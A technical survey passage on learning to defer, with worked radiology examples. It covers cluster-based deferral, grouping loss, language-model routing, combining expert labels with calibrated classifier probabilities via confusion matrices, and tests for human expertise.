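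K-means can group cases that look alike even when the expert is better on some of them and the classifier is better on others. For example, it might cluster scans by brightness when the radiologist's advantage over the classifier depends on whether the patient has had surgery. *Doing More with Less* (2025), a survey of methods for choosing among language models, describes k-means clusters that failed to carry over from training data to test data. It also reports clusters that did too little to separate the models, so the model assigned to a cluster was often the best one overall. People may also find it hard to say what the cases in a k-means cluster have in common.

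A decision tree uses the labels to choose a series of yes-or-no questions that divide the cases by their features. At each step, the training algorithm picks the question that most reduces the prediction error. For deferral, the designer can train the tree to predict the score of +1, 0 or −1, so that it separates cases by the expert's lead. The resulting tree is easy to read, but even a valuable question may explain little of the variation between single cases. Splitting cluster B by treatment reduces the variance of the score by only about 7%, and in a small sample an irrelevant question could easily appear to do as well.

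Known subgroups, such as hospital site or scanner type, need no clustering algorithm and are the easiest to explain. They work well if someone already has good reason to expect the expert's accuracy to differ between them. *Designing Closed Human-in-the-loop Deferral Pipelines* (Keswani, Lease and Kenthapadi, 2022) gives the examples of matching moderators to posts in their own dialect and recruiters to applicants in their own field. Subgroup membership can be uncertain. *Towards Unbiased and Accurate Deferral to Multiple Experts* (Keswani, Lease and Kenthapadi, 2021), which studied offensive posts on Twitter, used another model to identify each post's dialect.

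### Grouping loss

A designer can check whether a classifier's confidence hides large differences between groups. Perez-Lebel, Le Morvan and Varoquaux (2022), in *Beyond calibration*, developed a way to estimate the size of these differences, which they call the grouping loss. Let S be the classifier's confidence in its answer, and let Y be 1 if the answer is right and 0 if it is wrong. Q is the true probability that the answer is right given all the features, and C is the average of Q over cases with the same S. The expected squared error of the confidence then has three parts:

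$$E[(S - Y)^2] = \underbrace{E[(S - C)^2]}_{\text{calibration}} + \underbrace{E[(C - Q)^2]}_{\text{grouping}} + \underbrace{E[(Q - Y)^2]}_{\text{irreducible}}.$$

In one of their examples, a classifier gives a confidence of 0.7 to cases from two regions whose true probabilities are 0.6 and 0.8. If the regions are equally large, the calibration loss is zero and the grouping loss is 0.1² = 0.01. As with the bedside and fixed-scanner scans, no single temperature can remove this loss.

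Q is unknown, so Perez-Lebel and colleagues estimate a lower bound on the grouping loss. They take cases with similar confidence, divide them into regions with a decision tree, and compare the share of correct answers across regions. They grow the tree on half of the cases, using features from the network's penultimate layer, and measure the shares on the other half. The estimate does not capture differences within a region, so the true grouping loss may be larger.

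Small regions also differ by chance. Suppose two regions have 15 cases each, with 9 right in one and 12 in the other. The apparent grouping loss is 0.01, but their correction for sampling noise reduces it to 0.003. With 150 cases in each region and the same proportions right, the corrected figure is 0.009. They recommend about a dozen cases per region, which is enough to estimate an average over many regions but far too few to decide who should handle the cases in any one region.

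They tested 15 vision networks trained on ordinary photographs. On a set of 30,000 paintings, toys, tattoos and other renditions of the same kinds of object, most of the networks had substantial grouping loss, and recalibration did not reduce it. One recalibrated network looked well calibrated overall but was strongly overconfident in one part of the data and underconfident in another. The networks had little or no grouping loss on ordinary photographs. Similarly, a language model that sorted questions by topic showed grouping loss only on topics absent from its training. Clusters are therefore likely to be most useful when incoming cases differ from the training data.

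Grouping loss depends only on the classifier, so it is not enough to decide whether to defer. If the radiologist's accuracy varied across regions by the same amount as the classifier's, the difference between them would be the same in every region, and a finer partition would not change any decision.

### How fine the partition must be

In June 2026, Nalisnick and colleagues proved when a partition is good enough for deferral. Their rejector estimates the expert's accuracy a(x) as the expert's true average accuracy in the cell that contains x, and compares this estimate with the classifier's top probability $\hat p(x)$. They assume that $\hat p(x)$ is constant within each cell and that exact ties between the expert and the classifier are negligible. Under these assumptions, the rejector minimises the system's risk if and only if no cell mixes cases where a(x) is above $\hat p(x)$ with cases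 where it is below (Theorem 4.1).

The proof starts from the cost of a wrong choice. Choosing the worse of the two on input x costs the difference between them, so the excess risk is

$$E\Big[\, \big| a(x) - \hat p(x) \big| \cdot \mathbf{1}[\text{wrong choice at } x] \,\Big].$$

The rejector correctly defers a whole cell if the expert is better everywhere in it, because the expert's average is then also above $\hat p$, and correctly keeps the cell if the expert is worse everywhere. In a mixed cell, the rejector still makes one decision for all the cases, which must be wrong for some of them.

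The condition depends only on which of the two is better, not on the size of the lead. Cluster C could contain scans where the radiologist leads by 5 points and others where the lead is 25, and deferring all of them would still be right. In principle two cells are enough, one for each decision-maker. But the boundary between them is hard to find, and it becomes more intricate as the expert's skill varies more finely from case to case. Nalisnick and colleagues point out that a rejector able to follow every such variation might capture so much of the expert's judgement that the expert would no longer be needed.

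The partition must also separate cases by the classifier's output, so that $\hat p(x)$ is constant within each cell. They recommend giving the rejector this output as an input, as Madras and colleagues did in 2018, though most later systems do not. In a cluster rule, the designer can divide each cluster by confidence. With five levels, the hospital's four clusters become 20 cells, and each cell needs its own labelled scans.

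The theorem is limited because its risk formula treats the classifier's stated confidence as its accuracy on every case. Suppose that confidence is 0.90 on all of cluster B. The radiologist's average accuracy there is 0.91, so the rejector defers the whole cluster, including the patients on drug treatment, where the radiologist is right 88% of the time. According to the formula, deferring those patients lowers accuracy by 2 points on 15% of scans, or 0.3 points overall. The classifier's real accuracy on them is 98%, so the true loss is 1.5 points overall. If its confidence had been 0.98 for those patients and 0.82 for the other half of the cluster, its output alone would have separated the two groups.

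Corollary 4.2 covers an expert who has side information beyond the input x. The rejector receives only x, so it can use only the expert's average accuracy for that x, across whatever side information the expert might have. Suppose the system cannot distinguish between the scans in a group, and the classifier is right on 85% of them. Half of the patients have earlier scans on paper, which only the radiologist can see. The radiologist is right 95% of the time for these patients and 65% for the others, an average of 80%. The best rejector therefore leaves the whole group to the classifier, which gets 85% right. If the rejector also received a record of which patients had earlier scans, it could defer only those patients, and 90% of the group would be classified correctly, provided the classifier is equally accurate on both halves.

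Dividing the scans more finely cannot recover those five points, because the two kinds of patient look identical to the system. The loss disappears only if the side information never changes whether the expert or the model is better. Nalisnick and colleagues suggest collecting the missing information only for cases near the boundary between deferring and keeping. They also find that combining the expert's answer with the model's handles side information more easily than delegation does. They support their results on delegation with proofs, and their experiments with human answers test combination.

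### Clusters in simulated deferral tasks

In a 2021 study, Keswani and colleagues tested whether a trained system can find such a boundary by itself. They created 1,000 points in three clusters. A straight line could separate the two classes in one cluster, while the labels in the other two were random. One simulated expert was always right in the first random cluster, another was always right in the second, and each guessed outside its own cluster.

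The classifier alone was right on 67% of the points. The joint system, which learned how much weight to give the classifier and each expert at every point, reached 100%. When it instead picked one decision-maker at random, in proportion to these weights, accuracy fell to 91%. A crowdsourcing method that gave each participant one reliability score reached 67%, because both experts were excellent in one place and useless in others. Another method, which modelled each participant's errors separately, reached 83%.

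Keswani and colleagues emphasise that knowing a point's cluster would only help in choosing which expert to ask, not in predicting a random label. Features that don't help the classifier may therefore still help the rejector.

The system in the 2022 study had a harder task, because it had no true labels and learned from the combined answers of the same fallible experts. The data had two clusters, one separable and one with random labels, and the best possible classifier had an accuracy of 75%. Each of two simulated experts was always right in one cluster and right 20% of the time in the other. As a weak hint, Keswani and colleagues gave the better expert for each cluster a starting weight of 0.6 and the other expert 0.4. In one run the system reached 92% accuracy, with 99% in the random cluster and 85% in the separable one. When all participants started with equal weights, accuracy was 60%.

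A second test used 40 simulated moderators and about 25,000 Twitter posts in two dialects. The system received hints about only two good moderators for each dialect, and a committee of five made each decision. Accuracy was 82%, compared with 79% for committees chosen at random. The result varied by about six points between repetitions, so this is weak evidence of an advantage.

### Routing questions among language models

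Engineers use the cluster rule to choose among language models, where the "expert" is a larger and more expensive model. Jitkrittum, Narasimhan and colleagues (2025), in *Universal Model Routing for Efficient LLM Inference*, describe a method for pools of models that change often:

1. Convert a large set of unlabelled prompts into numerical vectors, called embeddings, and group them with k-means.
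2. Assign a smaller set of prompts with known answers to these clusters.
3. Run each model on the labelled prompts and record its error rate in every cluster.
4. Send each new prompt to the model with the lowest sum of error rate and weighted cost in the prompt's cluster.

To add a new model, the operator only has to run it on the labelled prompts, without retraining the router. A hospital could add a new radiologist the same way, by having them read a fixed set of scans.

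Jitkrittum and colleagues proved an upper bound on the router's extra error compared with the best possible router. For each prompt, the bound uses the largest gap, among the models, between a model's error rate on that prompt and its error rate on the prompt's cluster. The bound is proportional to the average of these gaps over all prompts, so small gaps ensure good routing. Routing can also be good in a cluster with large gaps if the same model is best for every prompt in it.

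Tests of the method used models that the router had not seen in training, including about a third of the 112 models in the EmbedLLM dataset. In most tests, k-means on embeddings gave the best balance of accuracy and cost. On EmbedLLM, it nearly matched a router trained with access to all the models. A method that looked up the nearest labelled prompts did worse, largely because it could not use the unlabelled ones.

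They also built clusters from seven yes-or-no attributes related to a prompt's difficulty. A language model labelled the training prompts with these attributes, and a simpler model learned to predict them for new prompts. These clusters did best when the new prompts differed from the training prompts. The next table shows results for routers built on conversations from the website Chatbot Arena and tested on EmbedLLM. The area under the accuracy-cost curve measures average performance across budgets.

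| Method | Area under the curve | Highest accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Same choice for every prompt | 0.507 | 51.9% |
| Nearest labelled prompts | 0.472 | 52.1% |
| k-means on embeddings | 0.529 | 54.5% |
| k-means on seven attributes | 0.545 | 55.8% |

Jitkrittum and colleagues think the attributes are robust because they are compact, replacing 768 numbers with seven. The result suggests that a few meaningful features work better than a detailed description when future cases may differ from past ones. But the gains are modest, and both decision-makers are models whose answers are cheap to collect, unlike a radiologist's.

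*Dynamic Model Routing and Cascading for Efficient LLM Inference* (2026) treats clustering as one of the main families of routing methods. For example, it describes the Avengers, a system that groups questions by meaning and sends each one to the smaller open models that did best on its cluster. The system then samples several answers and takes a majority vote.

### Learning the regions during use

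A new system may have no records for estimating accuracy. In *Minimizing Human Intervention in Online Classification*, Réveillard, Proutiere and colleagues (2026) study a system that starts with no labels and can ask an expert who is always right. For each class, the system keeps the smallest region without dents or holes (the convex hull) that contains all the inputs the expert has put in that class. If a new input falls inside one of these regions, the system answers by itself. Otherwise, it asks the expert.

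With a single feature, the regions are intervals. If the expert has labelled shadows of 4 mm and 9 mm as harmless and one of 14 mm as a tumour, the system labels a 7 mm shadow harmless and defers an 11 mm one to the expert. It never makes a mistake if each class occupies one convex region. The regions grow with every deferred case, so the expert gradually receives fewer cases.

The method becomes much less efficient with many features, because a few points enclose almost none of the space. After T inputs with d features, the bound on the total penalty for questions and errors grows as (log T)^d. Réveillard and colleagues therefore added a version with an adjustable threshold that lets the system guess outside the known regions. On question-answering data, this version did better than the existing methods they tested. Unlike learning to defer, this work still assumes a perfect expert.

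### When people choose by category

People also decide by clusters when they choose whether to hand a task to a machine. *Designing Algorithmic Delegates* (Greenwood, Levy and colleagues, 2025) models a person who can see only some features of each case. Cases that look the same to the person form a category. The person compares their own expected performance with the machine's across the category and makes the same choice for every case in it. As in cluster B, the person ends up delegating some cases they should keep and keeping some they should delegate.

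The machine's designer can respond by training it for the categories in which people will use it. In one example, travellers never let an AI agent book their business trips, because the right choice depends on company rules that the agent doesn't know. The designer can ignore business trips and improve the agent on personal travel. Greenwood and colleagues show that choosing the best machine for such a team, instead of the machine that performs best alone, can improve the team's performance by an arbitrarily large factor.

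Once a hospital defers cluster C, the classifier no longer needs to classify those scans, so the hospital can retrain it on the other three clusters, measure the leads again and revise the rule. Greenwood and colleagues found that repeating such adjustments leads to a machine that no further small change would improve, although a different division of the categories might be better. Finding the best division is computationally hard in general, but efficient methods exist when the person or the machine has access to only a few features. In their simulations, repeated adjustment often came close to the best result.

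## Combining the expert's answer with group-wise calibrated probabilities

When a rejector defers a scan to the radiologist, whether case by case or by cluster, the radiologist's answer is final and the system discards the classifier's probabilities, which may still be useful. If the classifier gives "tumour" a probability of 0.75 and the radiologist calls the scan an infection, the hospital can weigh the two pieces of evidence against each other. In one form of partial deferral, the system asks the expert but keeps the classifier's output and computes the final answer from both.

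### Another meaning of the term

"Partial deferral" has no settled meaning. Rayan and Tewari (2025), in *Learning to Partially Defer for Sequences*, use it for systems that hand over part of an output, such as a few words of a summary. Their token-level version decides separately for each token (a word or part of a word) and averages the loss of Madras and colleagues over all positions. The model continues from whatever the expert supplied, so one early correction can prevent several later errors. For experts that can't work one token at a time, Rayan and Tewari propose one-time deferral, in which the rejector picks a point in the sequence and the expert completes everything after it.

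They tested both versions with machines as experts. In the summarisation task, a small language model wrote one-line summaries of news articles and could call on a larger model. In the route-planning task, a neural network started a tour of 50 cities and an exact solver finished it. The table shows how much each method improved the trade-off between quality and the number of deferred tokens, compared with deferring at random:

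| Method | Route planning | Summarisation |
|---|---|---|
| Best method that defers whole outputs | 6.2% | 0.4% |
| One-time deferral | 11.5% | 2.4% |
| Token-level deferral | not tested | 7.6% |
| Perfect rejector | 100% | 15.5% |

The token-level result is about half of what a perfect rejector could achieve. The one-time result for summaries is within the noise, since it varied by four points between runs. Token-level deferral suits a second model better than a person, who would have to supply single words on request. The rest of this section covers classification, which involves deciding only one label.

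### Bayes' rule with a confusion matrix

*Combining Human Predictions with Model Probabilities via Confusion Matrices and Calibration* (Kerrigan, Smyth and Steyvers, 2021) presents the standard method. It merges a classifier's probabilities with a single label from a person, who doesn't have to say how confident they are.

Let $p_j$ be the classifier's calibrated probability for class j, and suppose the expert answers i. Bayes' rule gives

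$$P(Y = j \mid M = i, p) = \frac{P(M = i \mid Y = j, p)\; p_j}{\sum_k P(M = i \mid Y = k, p)\; p_k}.$$

The term $P(M = i \mid Y = j, p)$ is hard to estimate because it depends on the classifier's whole output. Kerrigan and colleagues assume conditional independence: among cases of the same true class, the classifier's output carries no information about what the expert will answer. The term then reduces to $\phi_{ij} = P(M = i \mid Y = j)$, the share of class-j cases that the expert labels i. These shares form the expert's confusion matrix, and the rule becomes

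$$P(Y = j \mid M = i, p) = \frac{\phi_{ij}\, p_j}{\sum_k \phi_{ik}\, p_k}.$$

Suppose the hospital now sorts scans into three classes, and the radiologist's past readings give this matrix:

| Radiologist's answer | True tumour | True infection | Truly healthy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tumour | 0.80 | 0.25 | 0.05 |
| Infection | 0.15 | 0.70 | 0.05 |
| Healthy | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.90 |

This radiologist often confuses tumours with infections but rarely mistakes either for a healthy lung. The classifier gives a new scan probabilities of 0.75 for tumour, 0.05 for infection and 0.20 for healthy. If the radiologist answers "infection", the three products are 0.15 × 0.75 = 0.1125, 0.70 × 0.05 = 0.035 and 0.05 × 0.20 = 0.01. Dividing each by their sum, 0.1575, gives 0.71, 0.22 and 0.06, so the system answers "tumour". The same steps for every possible answer give:

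| Radiologist's answer | How often | Tumour | Infection | Healthy | System's answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tumour | 62% | 0.96 | 0.02 | 0.02 | Tumour |
| Infection | 16% | 0.71 | 0.22 | 0.06 | Tumour |
| Healthy | 22% | 0.17 | 0.01 | 0.82 | Healthy |

The system overrules the radiologist's answer if it is "infection" and accepts it if it is "healthy". On scans like this one, the classifier alone is right 75% of the time, the radiologist alone 81.5%, and the combination 89%. No rejector could match that by choosing between the classifier and the radiologist in advance.

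The gain in accuracy depends on having at least three classes. With two, the only sensible options on a given scan are to give the classifier's answer whatever the radiologist says or to repeat the radiologist's answer. An ideal rejector could make the same choice beforehand. Even then, combination produces a probability for the final answer and doesn't need a separately trained rejector to decide whose answer to use.

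Calibration matters because the formula treats the classifier's probabilities as accurate. Suppose an overconfident classifier gave the same scan 0.96 for tumour and 0.04 for healthy. If the radiologist answered "healthy", the products would be 0.05 × 0.96 = 0.048 for tumour and 0.90 × 0.04 = 0.036 for healthy. The system would therefore answer "tumour" whatever the radiologist said, and accuracy would fall back to 75%.

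### Learning the matrix from few answers

With ten classes, a confusion matrix has 90 free entries, and most of them describe rare mistakes. If a radiologist has read 20 tumours and called none of them healthy, the raw estimate of that mistake's probability is zero. A single answer of "healthy" would then rule out a tumour, even if the classifier gave a tumour a probability of 0.99.

Kerrigan and colleagues avoid this with a prior, which acts like a set of imaginary past answers. In the three-class example, the hospital might add ten imaginary readings of tumours, eight correct and one for each of the two possible mistakes. The estimate then becomes 1/30, or about 0.03. As real readings accumulate, they outweigh the imaginary ones. Kerrigan and colleagues' own prior assumes that the person is equally accurate on every class and sets that accuracy to the classifier's. They also put a prior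 on the temperature, centred on moderate overconfidence.

With these priors, ten labelled images were enough to produce a combination that beat both the person and the classifier. Kerrigan and colleagues tested it on the human answers in CIFAR-10H and ImageNet-16H. Two of their error rates were:

| Data and classifier | Classifier | Person | Combination |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10H, ResNet-164 | 6.10% | 4.62% | 2.85% |
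| ImageNet-16H, VGG-19 | 11.1% | 9.99% | 6.62% |

The classifier's case-by-case probabilities were essential on CIFAR-10H, where a version of the method that kept only its top label did not combine the two effectively. Combining two machine classifiers in the same way often failed to beat the better one, probably because they tend to make the same mistakes. The human answers in these tests came from many people, since each participant labelled only about 200 of the CIFAR-10H pictures and Kerrigan and colleagues drew one answer at random for each picture. Results were similar when they fitted the method to individual participants.

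They also developed a version for records without true labels. It alternates between estimating the labels from both sources and re-estimating the matrix and temperature from those labels. This version needs more human answers, but it also ended up more accurate than either source alone.

### Asking only about uncertain cases

The method of Kerrigan and colleagues needs a human answer for every case, so it saves no expert time. In 2023, Gupta, Jain and colleagues, in *Take Expert Advice Judiciously*, proposed using it only on the cases that a classifier defers. Their complete system takes an already trained classifier and handles a new image as follows:

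1. Assign the image to one of several k-means clusters.
2. Correct the classifier's probabilities with the temperature fitted to that cluster.
3. Defer if the top probability is below 1 − r, where r is the expert's fee divided by the cost of an error.
4. If the system defers, combine the expert's answer with the corrected probabilities, using a confusion matrix fitted to that cluster. Otherwise, give the classifier's answer.

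The threshold is Chow's rule with r as the penalty for declining, so it doesn't account for the expert's mistakes. If the expert's answer were final, the optimal rule with r = 0.1 and an expert who is right 95% of the time would defer below 0.85 instead of 0.90.

Group-wise calibration fits a separate temperature to each cluster by the usual method. Gupta and colleagues choose the number of clusters with the elbow rule, adding clusters until another one would barely reduce the k-means loss. They motivate group-wise calibration with a plot of one class, cars, on which the network looked badly calibrated even after a single temperature had corrected its overall calibration.

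That plot is weaker evidence than it seems, because sorting images by their true class makes any imperfect classifier look miscalibrated. Suppose a classifier correctly gives each of 100 images a 0.8 probability of showing a car and a 0.2 probability of showing a truck. It answers "car" every time, so it is right on all 80 cars and wrong on all 20 trucks, even though its probabilities need no correction. The true class of a new image is also unknown, so a system couldn't use it to choose a temperature. Clusters based on the input avoid both problems.

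In a small cluster, a classifier may again make no mistakes on its calibration cases and so get a temperature of zero. The best classifier in this study, which was right 96.3% of the time, would have a 15% chance of making no mistakes on 50 images. The system would then assign a probability of 1 to the classifier's answer for every image in that cluster and never refer one to the expert.

### What each step gained

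Gupta and colleagues added the parts one at a time and tested them on CIFAR-10H with four networks. The expert, sampled from the human answers, was right 95% of the time. For ResNet-110, the weakest network, at r = 0.1, they report that accuracy rose from 94.4% with the plain threshold to 96.24% with the full system. Deferrals also rose, from 877 to 1,563, so a fair comparison has to account for both changes.

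If an error costs 1, each deferral costs 0.1. Two of the paper's tables give the size of the test set as 5,000 images. This fits the other figures, because CIFAR-10H has 10,000 images in total, some of which must go to fitting the temperatures and matrices, and one test with ResNet-110 had 3,002 deferrals. On that basis the total costs are:

| System | Accuracy | Deferrals | Errors | Total cost |
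|---|---|---|---|---|
| Classifier alone | 88.9% | 0 | 555 | 555 |
| Threshold on raw probabilities | 94.4% | 877 | 280 | 368 |
| One temperature for all images | 95.9% | 1,595 | 205 | 365 |
| One temperature per cluster | 95.75% | 1,563 | 213 | 369 |
| Combination, one confusion matrix | 96.0% | 1,563 | 200 | 356 |
| Combination, one matrix per cluster | 96.24% | 1,563 | 188 | 344 |
| Expert alone on every image | 95% | 5,000 | 250 | 750 |

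The plain threshold produced most of the saving, cutting the cost from 555 to 368. Calibration then raised accuracy by 1.5 points but hardly changed the cost. It added 718 deferrals and prevented 75 errors, so the extra fees of 72 offset nearly all of the benefit. With fewer than about 4,800 test images, calibration would have increased the cost.

The effect is small because, with two classes, dividing all the scores by one temperature never changes which images are the least certain. It only changes how many fall below the threshold, which the designer could also do by moving the threshold. With ten classes, the order of the images by certainty can change a little. The threshold was also already too high for an expert who makes mistakes. The network's overconfidence had accidentally made up for part of this by keeping some images above the threshold, and correcting the overconfidence removed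 that compensation.

A calibrated classifier may also give similar confidence to its right and wrong answers. *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (2026) found this on some of its datasets and distinguishes calibration from discrimination, which is how well confidence separates right answers from wrong ones. Separate temperatures for each cluster can improve discrimination, because they can move an image from an overconfident cluster below one from an underconfident cluster in the confidence ranking. At r = 0.1, however, clustering saved 32 deferrals and added about 7 errors, a slight loss. Gupta and colleagues report improvements at other cost ratios.

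Combination helped more. It removed about 25 errors, in two steps of about 12 each, without changing the deferrals. Each step may be due to chance, since it raised accuracy by about 0.25 points and the standard error of an accuracy near 96% on 5,000 images is 0.28 points. Both systems were tested on the same images, so a better test counts the images on which exactly one of them was right. If there were more than about 40 such images, a net gain of 12 would fall within the usual 95% margin of error. The two steps together gained 24 or 25 images, which would fall outside that margin with up to about 156 such images. The evidence is therefore stronger for the overall benefit of combination than for the separate benefit of a matrix for each cluster.

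Combining on deferred images also compares well with asking the expert about every image. Gupta and colleagues report 96.1% accuracy for the original method of Kerrigan and colleagues with ResNet-110. At r = 0.1, the fees for its 5,000 expert answers bring the total cost to 695. That is about twice the cost of Gupta and colleagues' own system, which reached about the same accuracy with fewer than a third as many answers.

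### Comparisons with trained rejectors

Gupta and colleagues also compared their system with two forms of learning to defer. The simulated expert always recognised six of the ten CIFAR-10 classes and guessed on the rest. Their own system used r = 0.01:

| System | Accuracy of classifier alone | Deferrals | System accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mozannar and Sontag's loss | 94.3% | 2,320 | 97.3% |
| Verma and Nalisnick's loss | 92.23% | 1,501 | 97.2% |
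| Combination, ResNet-110 | 88.9% | 3,002 | 97.14% |
| Combination, ResNet-164 | 93.5% | 1,916 | 98.66% |
| Combination, PreResNet-164 | 94.8% | 1,820 | 98.74% |
| Combination, DenseNet-BC | 96.3% | 1,426 | 99.4% |

No two rows use the same classifier, so we can't tell from the table how much of the difference comes from the method. The closest match is between Mozannar and Sontag's system and the combined system with PreResNet-164. The PreResNet-164 classifier is half a point more accurate than Mozannar and Sontag's, and the combined system is 1.4 points more accurate than theirs with 500 fewer deferrals. This suggests that combination has an advantage, but the networks also differ in design and training. With ResNet-110, the combined system deferred more often than both trained systems and was slightly less accurate.

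Bayes' rule also suits this expert. When the expert names one of the four unfamiliar classes, the picture must belong to one of those four, because the expert never misses the other six. The combination therefore rules out six classes and lets the classifier choose among the remaining four, whereas a rejector that accepts the expert's answer as final would be wrong on most of these pictures. This helps explain why the systems reached higher accuracy with this expert, who is right on only about 64% of pictures, than with the CIFAR-10H expert, who is right on 95%. With ResNet-164, for instance, accuracy was 98.66% with the simulated expert and 97.74% with the human answers.

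With every network, the number of deferrals was the same for both experts, because a rule that depends only on the classifier's confidence sends the same pictures to a specialist as to a generalist.

### When an answer is worth its fee

The confusion matrix contains enough information for a better rule. Before asking, the system can work out its expected accuracy once it has the answer and subtract its accuracy without it:

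$$V(p) = \sum_i \max_j \big( \phi_{ij}\, p_j \big) - \max_j p_j.$$

Asking is worthwhile if V(p) exceeds r. Suppose two scans each have a 0.80 probability of tumour, with the remaining 0.20 on "healthy" for the first and on "infection" for the second. With the radiologist's matrix from earlier, asking raises expected accuracy from 80% to 94% on the first scan but only to 82% on the second, because this radiologist is poor at telling tumours from infections. At r = 0.1, the hospital should ask only about the first. Gupta and colleagues' threshold treats the scans alike and defers both.

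V(p) is never negative, since the system can always ignore the expert's answer. Gupta and colleagues claim that their combined system is always more accurate than the classifier, whatever the expert's accuracy. A nonnegative V(p) supports the weaker claim that the system is never less accurate, but only if the probabilities and the matrix are right and the independence assumption is true. V(p) also does not include the cost of consulting the expert, so the system may pay for answers that don't improve its accuracy.

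*PLACO* (Mallela, Kumar and colleagues, 2026) extends this approach to several people with different fees. It predicts each person's answer before deciding whom to ask. The probability that a person will answer i is $\sum_j \phi_{ij}\, p_j$, the same sum that gave the "How often" column for the radiologist. The system scores each person using their most likely answer and their accuracy on their worst class, and consults those who score highly enough. It then multiplies the classifier's probabilities by an entry from each person's matrix. This multiplication assumes that people's mistakes are independent once the true class is fixed.

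The predicted answers matched the real ones only 25% to 35% of the time. Choosing people based on these predictions still matched the accuracy of a method that sees everyone's answer before choosing, at a much lower cost. However, the test favoured asking for help. The two classifiers were right on only 57% and 43% of images, and Mallela and colleagues simulated the answers of 5 to 15 people with accuracies between 30% and 90%. Their main selection method also ignores the size of each fee and saves money only by consulting fewer people. Another version caps the total at about a tenth of the average cost of asking everyone, but this reduced accuracy, especially in small teams.

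### Calibration after combination

Nalisnick and colleagues also studied how combining a classifier's answer with a person's affects calibration. They assume that the classifier is calibrated within one set of groups and the person within another, which might reflect a patient's history, for example. The person gives only one label, sampled from the probabilities they privately assign to the classes.

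They proved that the best possible combination stays calibrated for the classifier's groups but, under mild conditions, loses calibration for the person's. Suppose the classifier cannot distinguish between two equally large groups of patients. Tumours are present in 90% of the first group and 60% of the second, and the radiologist knows this from the histories. The radiologist therefore answers "tumour" for 90% of the first group and 60% of the second. Of the patients with this answer, three in five come from the first group, so the system's best estimate for all of them is

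$$0.6 \times 0.90 + 0.4 \times 0.60 = 0.78.$$

This estimate is right on average but 12 points too low for the first group and 18 points too high for the second. The radiologist knew the difference but could not convey it in a one-word answer. Asking the radiologist several times, or asking several similar people, would recover some of that information. Another remedy is to train the classifier to be calibrated within each of the radiologist's groups as well as on average.

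Nalisnick and colleagues simulated a classifier and a person who each sorted cases into four groups. The combined prediction had a calibration error of zero within the classifier's groups. Within the person's groups, the error was 0.090 when the person and the classifier used related features and 0.144 when their features were independent. A person with independent features is no less useful despite the larger error, because those features add new information and the combination uses part of it.

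Kerrigan and colleagues' formula has the same limitation and another that comes from the independence assumption. If the person and the classifier look at the same features, the formula counts the same evidence twice. Suppose 70% of scans with a certain appearance show a tumour, and the classifier correctly gives them 0.70. The radiologist sees nothing else and answers "tumour" on 70% of these scans, whether or not there is one. The answer therefore carries no new information, and the probability should stay at 0.70. But if the radiologist is right 80% of the time on scans in general, for both classes, the formula gives

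$$\frac{0.8 \times 0.70}{0.8 \times 0.70 + 0.2 \times 0.30} = 0.90$$

after an answer of "tumour" and 0.37 after "no tumour". The system always adopts the radiologist's answer and is right on 58% of these scans, compared with 70% for the classifier alone.

An overconfident classifier would do better here. If it gave 0.85 instead of 0.70, the expert's answer of "no tumour" would lower the probability only to 0.59, so the system would still answer "tumour" and be right 70% of the time. The overconfidence offsets the double counting, so improving the classifier's calibration can make the combined system worse.

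Nalisnick and colleagues tested this prediction on ImageNet-16H, where people and networks see the same pictures. They varied one network's confidence by changing its temperature, then combined each version with one of the about six human answers available for each picture. The best-calibrated version never gave the best combined predictions, and results on CIFAR-10H were similar.

This seems to contradict Kerrigan and colleagues, who ran a similar test with the same type of network and level of image noise. They found that a calibrated network combined better than overconfident and underconfident versions of it. But the versions they highlight are far apart, with calibration errors of 1.65% for the calibrated network and 8.94% and 17.93% for the others. Nalisnick and colleagues tried a series of temperatures to find the best one. Both results can be true if the best temperature differs somewhat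 from the calibrated one and extreme temperatures are worse than either. A hospital choosing a temperature could fit it to the accuracy of the combined answers instead of the classifier's calibration.

For a more controlled test, Nalisnick and colleagues used HAM10000, the collection of skin-lesion images. The classifier saw only the image, and they simulated people with access to different information:

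| What the simulated person used | Which classifier gave the best combined accuracy |
|---|---|
| Age, sex and place on the body | The best calibrated |
| Image, age, sex and place on the body | The third-best calibrated |
| The same image, through the same network | The worst calibrated |

As the theory predicts, calibration helped most when the person's information was separate from the classifier's. This pattern also held when Nalisnick and colleagues made the simulated people less reliable by replacing 10% to 30% of their answers with wrong ones, or 20% to 40% with one fixed diagnosis. Across four simulated people, seven kinds of corruption and two measures of probability quality, the prediction was correct in 55 of 56 comparisons. The exception was a weak image reader with the most noise, whose answers may have carried too little information for double counting to matter.

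Using a separate confusion matrix for each cluster can reduce double counting in some cases. If the radiologist and the classifier both do badly on blurred scans, their mistakes coincide more often than they would if they were independent. Within the cluster of blurred scans, the mistakes may be close to independent, and a matrix for that cluster would then be valid. Separate matrices would not help with the scans in the example above, which already look identical to both the radiologist and the classifier. Each extra cluster also leaves less data per matrix. With 5,000 labelled images in five equal clusters, an expert who is 95% accurate makes about 50 mistakes per cluster, spread over 90 possible kinds of confusion.

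A hospital with more data could train a second model to predict the true class from the classifier's probabilities and the radiologist's answer. This model can learn from the records how much the two overlap, so it need not assume they are independent. Kerrigan and colleagues tried a simple version, logistic regression, and found that it sometimes made slightly fewer errors than Bayes' rule but needed far more labelled cases to do so.

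## Groups in which human judgement adds information

The k-means clusters in the last two sections group cases with similar features, whether or not the expert knows anything about them that the model misses. *Human Expertise in Algorithmic Prediction* (Alur, Raghavan and Shah, 2024) instead groups cases that no model in a chosen class can tell apart. If a radiologist's answers still correlate with the true diagnoses within such a group, the radiologist is adding information that none of those models could supply.

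An expert can add information while being less accurate than the model overall. For example, a doctor who weighs test results crudely may still ask each patient about blood thinners, which the records don't mention.

### Patients with identical records

The simplest group of this kind contains patients with identical recorded features. Any algorithm that reads only the record must give them the same prediction, so a doctor who can tell which of them will fall ill is using other information. Alur, Laine and colleagues (2023), in *Auditing for Human Expertise*, built a statistical test on this idea:

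1. Pair up patients whose features are the same, or nearly so.
2. Count the expert's errors on these pairs.
3. In each pair, swap the expert's two answers with probability one half, and count the errors again.
4. Repeat step 3 many times. The p-value is the share of rounds in which the swapped answers do better than the real ones, counting ties as half.

If the expert's answers depend only on the recorded features and chance, swapping the answers makes no difference on average. A very small p-value therefore suggests that the expert knows something beyond those features.

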